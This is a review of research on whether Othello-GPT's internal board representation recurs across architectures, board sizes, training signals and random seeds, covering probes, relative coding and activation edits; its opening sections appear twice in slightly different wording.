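# Do Othello board representations recur across architectures, random seeds and training data?

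## The original experiment and what counts as repeating it

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. It has the same design as the GPT language models but was trained only on lists of moves, with one token (unit of input) per move. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it to find out whether a network that learns by predicting the next item in a sequence only picks up correlations between items or also forms an internal representation of the process that produces the sequence. In Othello, that process is the changing board. They could read the board from the network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its prediction.

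*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the experiment as the best-known case of its kind, but the results that made it well known come from a single trained network. Networks with different random starting weights, architectures or training games might represent the board differently or not at all. Researchers use "universality" for the strong claim that separately trained models represent the same things in the same way, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation.

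### From a board to a list of tokens

Othello is a two-player game, black against white, on an 8 by 8 board. Under World Othello's *Official rules for the game Othello*, each new disc must outflank the opponent, which means that it and another disc of the same colour stand at the two ends of an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of opposing discs. The player then flips every outflanked disc to their own colour. A player must move if they can outflank a disc, and otherwise forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

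In the coordinates of *Reversi (Othello)*, a rules page for players, black starts with discs on E4 and D5 and white with discs on D4 and E5. Black moves first. If black plays D3, the white disc on D4 is between black discs on D3 and D5, so it flips to black. White can then play C3, C5 or E3.

The written record of black's move is just "D3", which omits D4, the square that changed colour. A list of moves gives only the square where each disc was placed. Later in a game, one move can flip discs along several lines at once, and the list omits all of these flips, so you have to replay the game to work out the board.

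Li and colleagues turned each game into a sequence drawn from 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, which hold discs at the start. They numbered the squares from A1, skipping the centre, so the opening D3, E3, F4 becomes 27, 33, 40. (They print the starting position as a mirror image, so their four opening moves have other names, but this does not affect the experiment.) The tokens do not record which player moved. Nor do they record forfeited turns, as Garg (2026) points out in *How High Is 0.6?*, so after a forfeit the network needs the state of the board to work out whose turn it is. Each token enters the network as a vector of random numbers that training then adjusts, so the input does not indicate that D3 and E3 are neighbours.

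### The network and its games

Othello-GPT is a transformer with 8 layers, 8 attention heads in each layer and a width of 512. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report in *From States to Dynamics* that it has 25.3 million parameters. For each position in the move sequence, the network keeps a vector of 512 numbers, the residual stream. In each layer, the attention heads copy information from earlier positions into this vector, then a small feed-forward network (an MLP) processes the vector and adds its result. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector into a score for each of the 60 possible next moves.

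Li and colleagues trained this design on two datasets. The championship dataset contains about 140,000 games that people played to win, 7,605 from one online archive and 132,921 from another. Four fifths of these were used for training. The synthetic dataset contains games in which a program chose randomly among the legal moves, with 20 million for training and a further 3.8 million for validation. Random play has no strategy to learn, so a network can do no better on these games than to spread its predictions over the legal moves.

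They scored each network by its legal-move error rate, the share of positions in which the top predicted move is illegal. An untrained network had an error rate of 93.29%. Training on championship games lowered it to 5.17%, and training on synthetic games lowered it to 0.01%. Garg tested the released synthetic network on 1,000 fresh random games and found a similar error rate of 0.06%, with a legal top move in 58,958 of 58,992 positions. The error rate was higher, at 1.33%, just after a forfeited turn.

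This measure covers only the top prediction. Cao and colleagues instead summed the probability the network assigns to all illegal moves, and found that it rises through the game to 7.1% at move 58. The two quantities are not comparable, and a later model whose top prediction was illegal 7% of the time would be far worse than this one.

To test whether the network had memorized its games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million synthetic games from which they had removed every game that begins with one particular opening move out of the four, a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was still 0.02%. The test sequences were not in its training data, but Li and colleagues note that some of the boards may have been, since different orders of moves can lead to the same position.

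### Reading the board with probes

A network could predict legal moves well without representing the board. To look for a board representation, Li and colleagues used probes, small classifiers that learn to predict some fact from a network's activations. Their probes predict the board state, meaning what is on each of the 64 squares after a given sequence of moves. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe trains.

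Write x for the residual stream vector at some layer. For one square, a linear probe computes

p(x) = softmax(W x)

where W is a matrix with three rows, for black, white and empty, and softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. Each row is a direction in the space of activations, and its score is high when x points that way. A full board takes 64 × 3 = 192 directions. A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer:

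p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ x))

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This allows the probe to combine several signals in x before it decides, which a single matrix cannot do.

The linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares at every layer of the network trained on synthetic games, not much better than the 26.7% or more on an untrained network. The nonlinear probes did far better on the trained network, with an error of 1.7% at layer 7, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of the untrained one. On the network trained on championship games, their error was 9.4% at its best layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

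The untrained network is an important control. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that a nonlinear probe might compute the board itself, in which case its success would be evidence about the probe rather than the network. But an untrained network also passes on some information about the moves, in scrambled form, so a probe that could work out the board from the moves alone should have done well there too, and it did not. This weakens the worry but doesn't quite remove it, because training might give the network features that fall short of a board representation but still let a probe compute the board.

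Garg's reanalysis adds a stricter control, using classifiers trained without access to the network. Their input recorded which player had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but not the flips that followed. They labelled 80% of squares correctly. In the same test, the linear probe for black, white and empty reached 74.5%, which is below what one gets by ignoring the flips altogether.

### Editing the board

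A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore intervened on the activations, changing them to encode a different board, and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match.

Each test starts from a partial game and a single square to alter, for example by turning a white disc black. The altered board, B′, has its own set of legal moves. They then adjusted the activations by repeated small steps,

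x′ ← x − α ∂L/∂x

where L measures how far the probe's output is from B′ and α sets the size of the step. This is the method that trains a probe, turned around: the probe stays fixed and the activations move. They edited only the latest position in the sequence, and did so at five successive layers, since later layers otherwise draw on information from before the edit. Finally they took the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on B′, and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves missed.

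Across 1,000 boards that can arise in legal play, the average was 0.12 errors per case with the edit, compared with 2.68 without it. Across 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. I find the second result more persuasive, because correlations learned from real games are of little help on impossible boards.

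## The original experiment and what counts as repeating it

Othello-GPT is a small neural network, built like the GPT language models, that predicts moves in the board game Othello. It was trained only on lists of moves, with one token (one unit of input) for each move, and was never given the rules or shown a board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it to test whether a network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence only collects correlations between items, or also forms an internal representation of the process that produces the sequence. In Othello, that process is the changing board. They could read the board from the network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its prediction.

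*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length work on language-model systems, presents the experiment as the best-known case of such representations. But the results that made it well known come from a single trained network. Networks with different random starting weights, architectures or training games might represent the board differently or not at all. Researchers use "universality" for the strong claim that separately trained models come to represent the same things in the same way, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation.

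### From a board to a list of tokens

Othello is a game for two players, black and white, on an 8-by-8 board. Under World Othello's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player must place each new disc so that it and another disc of the same colour stand at the two ends of an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of opposing discs. This is called outflanking, and the player then flips every outflanked disc to their own colour. A player forfeits a turn only when they cannot outflank any disc. The game ends when neither side has a move, and the player with more discs wins.

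In the coordinates of *Reversi (Othello)*, a rules page for players, black starts with discs on E4 and D5 and white with discs on D4 and E5, and black moves first. If black plays D3, it outflanks the white disc on D4 between D3 and D5 and flips it. White can then play C3, C5 or E3.

The written record of black's move is just "D3" and omits the colour change at D4. A list of moves shows where each disc was placed but leaves out every flip, and later in a game one move can flip discs along several lines at once. Working out the board position from the list therefore requires replaying the game.

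Li and colleagues turned each game into a sequence drawn from 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, which already hold discs at the start. They numbered the squares from A1, skipping the centre, so the opening D3, E3, F4 becomes 27, 33, 40. (They list the opening moves for a mirror image of the standard starting position, so theirs have different names, but this makes no difference.) The tokens do not identify the player or, as Garg (2026) points out in *How High Is 0.6?*, record forfeited turns, so after a forfeit one needs to know the board to tell whose turn it is. Each token enters the network as a vector of random numbers that training then adjusts, so the input does not show that D3 and E3 are neighbours.

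### The network and its games

Othello-GPT is a transformer that has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) gives its size as 25.3 million parameters. For each position in the move sequence, the network keeps a vector of 512 numbers called the residual stream. In every layer, the attention heads copy information into this vector from earlier positions, then a small feed-forward network processes the vector and adds its result. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector into a score for each of the 60 possible next moves.

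Li and colleagues trained this design on two datasets. The championship dataset has about 140,000 games that people played to win, 7,605 from one online source and 132,921 from another. They used four fifths of these games for training. The synthetic dataset has 20 million games for training and 3.8 million for validation, in which a program chose each move at random from the legal ones. Random play has no strategy to learn, so a network can do no better on synthetic games than spread its predictions over the legal moves.

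They scored each network by its legal-move error rate, the share of positions in which its top predicted move is illegal. The rate was 93.29% for an untrained network, 5.17% for one trained on championship games, and 0.01% for one trained on synthetic games. Garg tested the released network trained on synthetic games on 1,000 fresh random games and got a similar result, with an illegal top move in 34 of 58,992 positions (0.06%). The error rate was higher, at 1.33%, just after a forfeited turn.

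This measure covers only the top prediction. Cao and colleagues instead added up the probability the network gives to all illegal moves, and found that it rises to 7.1% at move 58. The two quantities are not comparable, because a model with a 7% error rate on its top move would be far worse than this one.

To test whether the network had memorized its games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million synthetic games from which they had removed every game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the error rate was still 0.02%. The test sequences were new to the network, but Li and colleagues note that some of the boards may not have been, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position.

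### Reading the board with probes

A network could predict legal moves well without representing anything like a board. To look for a board representation, Li and colleagues used probes, small classifiers that learn to predict some fact from a network's activations. Their probes predict the board state, meaning what is on each of the 64 squares after a given sequence of moves. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe trains.

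Write x for the residual stream vector at some layer. For one square, a linear probe computes

p(x) = softmax(W x)

where W is a matrix with three rows, for black, white and empty, and softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. Each row is a direction in the space of activations, and its score is high when x points that way. A full board takes 64 × 3 = 192 directions. A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer:

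p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ x))

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden layer lets the probe combine several signals in x before it decides, which a single matrix cannot do.

The linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares at every layer of the network trained on synthetic games, not much better than the 26.7% or more on an untrained network. The nonlinear probes did far better on the trained network, with an error of 1.7% at layer 7, compared with 26.2% on the untrained network. On the network trained on championship games, their error was 9.4% at the best layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but apparently in an essentially nonlinear form.

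*Agentic Large Language Models* warns that a nonlinear probe might compute the board itself, in which case its success would not show that the network represents the board. The untrained network is an important control for this. It also passes on some information about the moves, in scrambled form, so a probe that could replay Othello unaided should have done well there too, but it did not. This weakens the worry but doesn't remove it, because training might give the network something short of a board from which a probe can compute the board.

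Garg's later test of the same network adds a stricter control, classifiers with no access to the network. Their input recorded which player had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but not which discs had since been flipped. They labelled 80% of squares correctly. In the same test, the linear probe for black, white and empty reached 74.5%, which is lower than one can get by ignoring flips.

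### Editing the board

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the network might not use it. Li and colleagues therefore intervened on the activations, changing them to encode a different board, and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match.

Each test starts from a partial game and a single square to alter, for example by turning a white disc black. The altered board, B′, has its own set of legal moves. They then adjusted the activations by repeated small steps,

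x′ ← x − α ∂L/∂x

where L measures how far the probe's output is from B′ and α sets the size of the step. This is the method that trains a probe, turned around: the probe stays fixed and the activations move. They edited only the latest position in the sequence, and did so at five successive layers, since later layers otherwise draw on information from before the edit. Finally they took the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on B′, and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves missed.

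With the edit, the network averaged 0.12 errors per case across 1,000 boards that legal play can reach, compared with 2.68 without it. Across 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The result on impossible boards is probably more persuasive, because those boards cannot have appeared in the network's training.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

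Gradient descent can push activations a long way from anything the network normally produces, so a simpler edit with the same effect would be better evidence. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found one by changing the labels. They took the synthetic network that Li and colleagues had released and trained linear probes to classify each square as mine, yours or empty, from the view of the player to move. This is relative coding. The square D4 shows how it differs from coding by colour:

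| Last move | Disc on D4 | Player to move | Relative label of D4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none (starting position) | white | black | yours |
| D3, by black | black | white | yours |
| E3, by white | black | black | mine |
| F4, by black | black | white | yours |

After D3 the disc stays black, while its label goes from yours to mine and back. The opening move does the reverse: it flips the disc but leaves the label alone, because the turn passes at the same moment. (Nanda and colleagues assigned the labels by odd and even move numbers, which gives the same answer as long as nobody has forfeited a turn.)

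With these labels, linear probes classified 90.9% of squares correctly at the earliest layer and 99.6% at the best layer. When the labels were black, white and empty, linear probes never exceeded 75.0%, while nonlinear probes reached 98.7%. Garg's check found nearly the same contrast, with a linear probe reaching 98.6% under relative coding and the classifiers that ignore flips reaching 81%.

Coding discs relative to the player to move explains why the earlier linear probes failed. Suppose the activations have a direction that is positive when D4 holds a disc of the player to move and negative when it holds an opponent's disc. A black disc then gives a positive value on black's turns and a negative value on white's, and a white disc does the opposite, so no threshold along that direction separates black from white. A probe with a hidden layer can combine this value with a second signal for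 whose turn it is, and the nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues may well have learned to do this. Relative coding also suits the task, since the network predicts moves for both sides and the rules for white are those for black with the colours exchanged.

Nanda and colleagues also simplified the edit by adding a multiple of the probe's direction for mine, yours or empty to the residual stream, without gradient descent. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per case, against 2.723 with no edit, and erasing a disc left 0.02 against 2.73. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, later edited several squares at once and still got close to zero errors. However, they tried a range of edit strengths for each test case, which probably lowered the reported error count.

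A researcher who trains a new model and tries only linear probes for black and white may wrongly report that the model doesn't represent the board. Baselines also don't carry over from one paper to another, since linear probes on an untrained network scored above 70% for Li and colleagues but at most 37% for Nanda and colleagues.

### Four claims, and two ways to test them

The statement that models trained on Othello represent the board covers at least four claims. The weakest is that a probe can decode the board from the model's activations much more accurately than from an untrained network's activations or from a summary of the moves that ignores flips. A further claim is that the model uses this board to choose its moves, and showing that requires an intervention.

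Universality is the claim that separately trained models share the geometry of the board representation, meaning the arrangement of its directions relative to one another. Testing it requires comparing models, whereas decoding and use can be tested in one model at a time. Lee and colleagues showed that the 192 probe directions in Othello-GPT can be rebuilt from a vector for each square, a vector for each label and a rule for combining the two. They also showed that the square vectors lie on a curved surface that follows the rows and columns of the board. A second network's raw directions would differ even if it had the same surface, because random starting weights favour no particular set of axes. Researchers can therefore first find the rotation that best maps one set of vectors onto the other without stretching (Procrustes alignment), and then measure the remaining mismatch.

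Finally, models might compute the board by the same steps, though two networks could also reach matching representations by different steps. Even for the original network, the steps are only partly clear. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the common account, that the network first updates the board and then derives the legal moves from it. Nanda and colleagues traced some of the early part. Attention heads in the first layer record which squares have been played, which lets a probe tell empty squares from occupied ones 98.9% of the time. Some heads attend only to the moves of the player to move, others only to the opponent's. But from about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, which does not fit the common account. Edits to the board representation still worked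 in those positions (0.112 errors against 1.988), so they suggest that the network contains more than one circuit for the task. If so, another network could easily use a different mixture of circuits.

Whether a study retrained the model or reanalyzed it matters as much as what the study claims. Retraining means training a new model from a new initialization, while reanalysis means studying a model that somebody else has already trained and released. Nanda and colleagues did a reanalysis, and so did Garg. Reanalysis can correct how a network is interpreted, as it did when the board representation, thought to be nonlinear, turned out to be linear. But repeated reanalyses of the same model still describe only one set of weights.

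Researchers can show that the board representation recurs only by training new models, and what they can conclude depends on what they change. If they change only the random seed, any difference between the two models comes from the seed. If they change the architecture or the training games, the new model usually has a new initialization as well, so they need to train several models of each kind to tell which change caused a difference.

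## Retraining the GPT with fewer layers, a smaller board or a different training signal

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, retrained Othello-GPT with 1 to 8 layers and either 1 or 8 attention heads per layer. Each network started from new random weights and trained on more than 20 million synthetic games. Other researchers have retrained Othello-GPT on fewer games, on a smaller board, or without part of the usual training signal.

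### Shallower networks

A network needs very little depth to play legally. Over 500 validation games (29,500 predictions), the smallest network, with one layer and one head, predicted an illegal move about 5% of the time. The other four networks that Hazineh and colleagues scored had error rates between 0.1% and 1.4%. However, a network with only a rough representation of the board can score well, because most positions offer several legal moves and its top prediction needs to match only one.

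The largest network, with 8 layers and 8 heads, has the same design as the original. Linear probes on its layers classified these shares of squares correctly:

| Layer | Black, white or empty | Mine, yours or empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75.7% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 99.5% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 99.5% |

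These figures almost exactly match those Nanda and colleagues found in the released network. So the linear board representation does not depend on the particular released weights, at least for this design and kind of data.

In the smaller networks, probe accuracy depended much more on the layer probed than on network size. First-layer probes did about equally well whether the network had 1, 4 or 8 layers, so probes on a one-layer network should reach about 91% accuracy, or about six wrong squares per board. Nearly all of these errors are probably discs assigned to the wrong player, since first-layer probes on the original network already distinguished empty squares from occupied ones almost perfectly. The board is about half full on average, so roughly one disc in six or seven is assigned to the wrong player.

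Still, 91% is well above the 81% that Garg's classifiers reached under relative coding while ignoring flips. The two figures come from different tests, but the gap suggests that even one layer captures some information about flips.

As in the original network, many attention heads attended only to one player's moves, even in a network with a single layer and 8 heads. In layers 3 and 4 of the 8-layer network, almost every head did this. In layers 7 and 8, about a quarter of the heads attended only to the first move of the game, which seems to contribute little to tracking the board.

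### Editing one layer at a time

The same three researchers, Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang, edited one layer at a time to find out which layers use the board. They describe the procedure most fully in a longer project report, *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*. Each test starts from a partial game with two possible next moves, A and B. The network receives the game with B played, and the edit is meant to make it predict as if A had been played instead.

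At the chosen layer, they use gradient descent, as Li and colleagues did, to find a vector that the linear probe decodes as the board after move A. They replace the residual stream vector at the latest position with this one and run the remaining layers. Then they compare the resulting move scores with the scores the network gives when the game really did continue with A, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. The scores are somewhat similar even without the edit, because the boards after A and B share many legal moves. They therefore measure how much the edit increases the similarity, averaged over 50 games.

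This test is in some ways harder than Li and colleagues' test, because the two boards can differ in many squares instead of one and the edit changes one layer instead of five.

The edit worked best about halfway through the 8-layer network and did almost nothing in the last two layers, even though the probes are most accurate there. A network with 4 layers and one head per layer behaved much like the 8-layer one, so a smaller GPT can also form and use a board representation. The edit failed in the one-layer network.

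Edits also worked better early in a game. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that late in the game, when few continuations remain, the network may fall back on surface statistics. In a report on the same project, Chiu and colleagues instead suspect the measure, because cosine similarity behaves differently when only a few moves have high scores. The difference between early and late edits is therefore weak evidence about the network. Counting wrong moves, as Li and colleagues did, would have avoided the problem.

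### Does a one-layer network use its board?

Hazineh and colleagues conclude that shallow networks encode the board but do not use it to choose moves. Their project report goes further and suggests that a network can succeed by memorization without relying on a board. Neither conclusion follows from the failed edit, because the only layer a probe can read in a one-layer network is also the last. Chiu and colleagues partly give this reason themselves.

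After the last layer, the network computes move scores from the residual stream with an essentially linear map. Whether a move is legal depends on a combination of squares, and a linear map cannot check such a combination in general because it only adds up separate contributions. Editing the board representation after the last layer should therefore fail even in a network that relied on the board completely. It does fail in the 8-layer network, which uses its board in earlier layers.

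If a one-layer network uses a board representation, it must do so inside its single layer, after the attention heads have gathered the moves and while the feed-forward network is turning them into predictions. An edit between these two steps would be a fair test, but Hazineh and colleagues edited only the output of whole layers, so their result leaves open whether a one-layer network uses a board representation.

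The failure in the second-to-last layer needs a different explanation, since a full layer still follows. The network has probably computed most of its move scores by then. Nanda and colleagues found that the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board, which supports this explanation. Whatever the cause, the layer with the most accurate probe is a poor guide to where the network uses the board.

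### Substituting a whole board

Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* found the same concentration in the middle layers using a separately trained network and a cruder edit. Baldwin trained the original 8-layer, 512-wide design for 40 epochs on 5 million synthetic games, a quarter of the original number, and added a token for forfeited turns. The error rate was 0.2%. Linear probes under relative coding were most accurate at layer 6 and exceeded 97% in each of layers 5 to 8. These accuracies are slightly below those of Hazineh and colleagues, but they trained their probes on more than a million games and he used 10,000, so the gap may be due to the probes' training data rather than the networks.

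Adding a probe direction at a single layer was enough to flip discs, and even to place a disc on a square that nobody had played. Sometimes the edit changed other squares too. In one example, flipping the disc on A1 from white to black also flipped B2, and the network then gave a low probability to B4, a legal move on the intended board. Probe directions for neighbouring squares overlap, and Baldwin could not tell whether the network stores them that way or the probe has picked up correlations between neighbours.

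To avoid the problem he replaced the whole board at once. If W is the probe's matrix, with 192 rows for the 64 squares and their three possible states, its pseudo-inverse W⁺ turns a desired board s into an activation vector:

x′ = W⁺ s

This is roughly the shortest vector that the probe reads as s. Baldwin then overwrote the entire residual stream at the latest position with x′. This substitution discards everything at that position except what a linear probe can read, whereas the edits by Li and colleagues and by Nanda and colleagues left most of the vector in place, including any useful information the probes had missed.

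The network still separated legal from illegal moves on the substituted board, though its probabilities were less even. Baldwin ran about 28,000 such substitutions, pairing positions from different games and adding up the probability given to illegal moves. The results were cleanest at layers 4 and 5. After substitutions at earlier layers, the board mostly reverted to that of the real game, because the attention heads kept reading the unedited earlier positions. At later layers, the network had already begun to work out its moves before the substitution. I think this is the best evidence in this group of studies that a retrained network uses its board, although Baldwin chose the target values in s by hand, from averages over real positions.

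He also looked for a representation of whose turn it is. A linear probe found it with more than 99% accuracy, and reversing it after the first layer made the later layers rebuild the board with most of the discs assigned to the other player. The rebuilt board contained errors, so reversing the turn signal does not cleanly swap the two players' discs. But the experiment suggests that the network works out which discs are "mine" and "yours" partly from a separate record of the turn, which fits the relative coding account supported by Nanda and colleagues' probes.

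Baldwin trained a second network on 5 million games in which each game had a favourite corner, and the players took the legal move closest to it 80% of the time. Its error rate was 0.2% on such games and 1.4% on ordinary random ones. Linear probes still read the board accurately and single-square edits still worked, so the network had formed the board representation despite a strong bias in the moves. The same editing method was much less successful at changing the favourite corner. It disturbed the board representation, and the network's moves remained partly biased towards the original corner.

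### A 6-by-6 board

Another replication used a 6-by-6 board, which leaves 32 possible moves, and 2 million random games without forfeited turns. The network kept 8 layers and 8 heads but had a width of 256 and about 6 million parameters. Its error rate was 0.03%, close to the original 0.01%. The first 11 predictions in a game and the last one were always legal, and the highest error rate was 1.4%, at move 27.

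Relative coding also worked in this network, where linear probes that classified squares as mine, yours or empty reached a peak accuracy of over 98%. A probe that identified only whose disc was on an occupied square was 99.1% accurate, and a probe for empty squares reached 99.99% by the middle of the second layer. Accuracy peaked in the sixth layer and then declined, perhaps because the directions for the board overlap with those for the predicted moves. The experiments did not include interventions on the board representation, so they add evidence that a probe can decode the board, but not that the network uses it.

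A network that replayed a full 6-by-6 game one move per layer would need about 31 layers. The network trained on the 6-by-6 board represents most of the board within six layers, so it must process many moves in parallel. This makes the 4-layer network's success less surprising. Depth limits how many dependent steps a network can carry out, but the network doesn't need a separate step for each move.

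None of these experiments isolates the effect of width. The 6-by-6 network is half as wide as the original, but it was also trained on a smaller board.

### Training each position only for its own prediction

All the networks discussed so far learned from the ordinary training signal. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) asked which part of that signal produces the board representation. They call a square useful in a given position if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. A network that predicts only the next move has no immediate use for the discs on useless squares, yet probes can read them.

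Training measures the prediction error at each position and sends corrections (gradients) back through the network to its weights. For the vector at, say, move 10, these corrections arrive in three ways. The error in predicting move 11 rewards whatever in the vector helps with that prediction (direct learning). Errors at later moves can also reach the vector, because attention heads at those positions read from it, and this rewards storing things at move 10 that matter only later (pre-caching). Finally, the network uses the same weights at every position, so whatever it learns to compute elsewhere tends to appear at move 10 as well (circuit sharing). Together they make up the whole gradient:

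∇L = ∇L(direct) + ∇L(pre-cached) + ∇L(shared)

The post *Distillation of 'Do language models plan for future tokens'* gives a simple artificial example of pre-caching. Each output is the current number plus the sines of the previous ten numbers. A number's sine is needed only for the ten outputs after its own position, so a network that computes the sine at that position is pre-caching it for later outputs.

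"Myopic" training blocks pre-caching but still allows circuit sharing. An attention head at move 20 compares its query with a key from each earlier position and copies in a weighted mix of their values. Myopic training leaves the forward pass unchanged, so move 20 can still read everything at moves 1 to 19. In the backward pass, it treats the keys and values from earlier positions as fixed numbers. The error at move 20 can change how the network processes move 20, but it cannot pass back through those keys and values to change what moves 1 to 19 store.

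Rofin and colleagues trained an ordinary and a myopic network with 6 layers, 4 heads and a width of 256 on 5.12 million random games, with one seed. In the ordinary network, linear probes recovered useful squares better than useless ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. To find out why, they repeated the training run exactly and measured how much each part of the gradient moved the activations towards their final values along the probe directions. These are the 95% confidence intervals for the totals, where a positive value means that the component helped to build the representation:

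| Component | Useful squares | Useless squares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning has no clear effect on useless squares, which the network still learns to represent through pre-caching and, apparently to a larger extent, circuit sharing. The measurements cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth turn, and Rofin and colleagues describe the results for individual squares as noisy. If they hold, the results would explain why the board representation is less reliable for squares that make no difference to the next move.

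The myopic network represented the board much worse than the ordinary one. It also trained less stably, and its loss and accuracy never matched the ordinary network's. Rofin and colleagues present these comparisons as curves, without quantifying the differences. Their board-probe results can't be compared with the percentages above because they are correlations between predicted and true values.

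Blocking pre-caching may remove the board representation, or it may just produce a worse network, which naturally has a worse board representation. The other experiments help a little to distinguish these explanations. On short children's stories, a myopic language model had a much higher loss than ordinary ones (3.29 against 2.53), but probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles did about as well on both. Poor prediction therefore doesn't make every probe perform worse.

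In a toy task where the network has to output the most frequent token so far, blocking pre-caching weakened the representation of that token before it was needed. The effect was clearest in networks that also used separate weights for the two halves of the sequence. Failure at the task can't explain this effect, because the myopic networks still reached 96% to 100% accuracy.

Othello looks more like their second toy task, in which one attention layer has to record which token came before each position so that a second layer can use the record later. Myopic networks reached only 76% on that task, against 99% or more for ordinary ones, because their training didn't teach the first layer to keep the record. Working out flips from a list of moves probably needs similar intermediate results. If so, myopic training damages the computation of the whole board, including the useful squares.

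The attribution figures raise the same problem. Pre-caching made no clear direct contribution to useful squares and a smaller one than circuit sharing did to useless squares. If myopic training removed only that contribution, board information should drop modestly, and mainly for useless squares. Rofin and colleagues report a large drop, measured over all squares combined. The experiment therefore supports the claim that this GPT needs pre-caching to learn Othello and its board well, but it cannot show how much of the board the GPT represents only for later moves. Comparing the myopic network with an ordinary one stopped early at the same loss, with separate probe scores for useful and useless squares, would give a much better estimate.

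### The retrained networks side by side

All probe figures are for linear probes under relative coding.

| Network | Board | Training games | Legal-move error rate | Board probe | Intervention on the board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazineh and colleagues: 1 layer, 1 head | 8×8 | over 20 million, random | about 5% | about 91%, as in layer 1 of the 8-layer network | tried, no effect |
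| Hazineh and colleagues: 4 layers, 1 head | 8×8 | over 20 million, random | between 0.1% and 1.4% | similar to the 8-layer network at the same layer | worked, except in the last two layers |
| Hazineh and colleagues: 8 layers, 8 heads, width 512 | 8×8 | over 20 million, random | between 0.1% and 1.4% | 90.8% to 99.5% | worked, mainly in the middle layers |
| Baldwin: 8 layers, width 512 | 8×8 | 5 million, random | 0.2% | over 97% in layers 5 to 8 | worked, whole boards best at layers 4 and 5 |
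| Baldwin: same design | 8×8 | 5 million, biased towards a corner | 0.2% (1.4% on random games) | high, no figure given | worked for single squares |
| 6-by-6 replication: 8 layers, 8 heads, width 256 | 6×6 | 2 million, random | 0.03% | over 98%; 99.1% for whose disc | not tried |
| Rofin and colleagues, ordinary: 6 layers, 4 heads, width 256 | 8×8 | 5.12 million, random | plotted only | correlation, plotted only | not tried |
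| Rofin and colleagues, myopic: same design | 8×8 | 5.12 million, random | worse than ordinary | much lower than ordinary | not tried |

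## What is known about random seeds

Nobody appears to have trained several Othello models that differ only in their random seed and then compared how they represent the board. Probes can read the board from retrained networks, but most of these networks also differ from the original in architecture or training games. Studies of them compared probe accuracies, not the representations themselves. The best clues about the effect of seeds come from research on language models and from close study of the original network.

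### What a seed changes

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In training, it usually fixes a network's initial weights and the order in which it sees the data. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023), which compares language models that differ only in initialization, cites earlier work in which these two factors contributed equally to differences in performance. It also cites a test in which changing the seed of the final training stage changed about 8% of a model's answers about whether one sentence follows from another.

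The seed can also affect how well training works. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight language models trained with the same recipe except for their initial weights and data order. Five reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text) between 19.0 and 19.7, but the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Othello training may be more reliable, but showing that would require multiple runs with different seeds.

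Even the five successful models scored between 0.248 and 0.274 on a separate word-prediction test. The paper treats later models as equal if their ranges overlap. Othello researchers have no such range to compare against. A small difference between two networks, or an unusual error rate in one, may come from the seed.

### Why identical boards can look unrelated

Suppose a network holds the board in its residual stream vector x, and a probe with matrix W reads it. Now let R be any rotation of the 512-dimensional space, and suppose a second network holds x′ = R x instead. A probe with the matrix W′ = W Rᵀ gives

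W′ x′ = W Rᵀ R x = W x

so it produces exactly the same scores. The second network can also make the same predictions, as long as the weights that read from and write to the residual stream rotate to match. (The normalization steps between layers restrict this a little.) The two networks then hold the same board, yet the direction for "D4 is mine" in one may have nothing to do with the direction for "D4 is mine" in the other. Two random directions in a space this large are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.035 according to Cao and colleagues.

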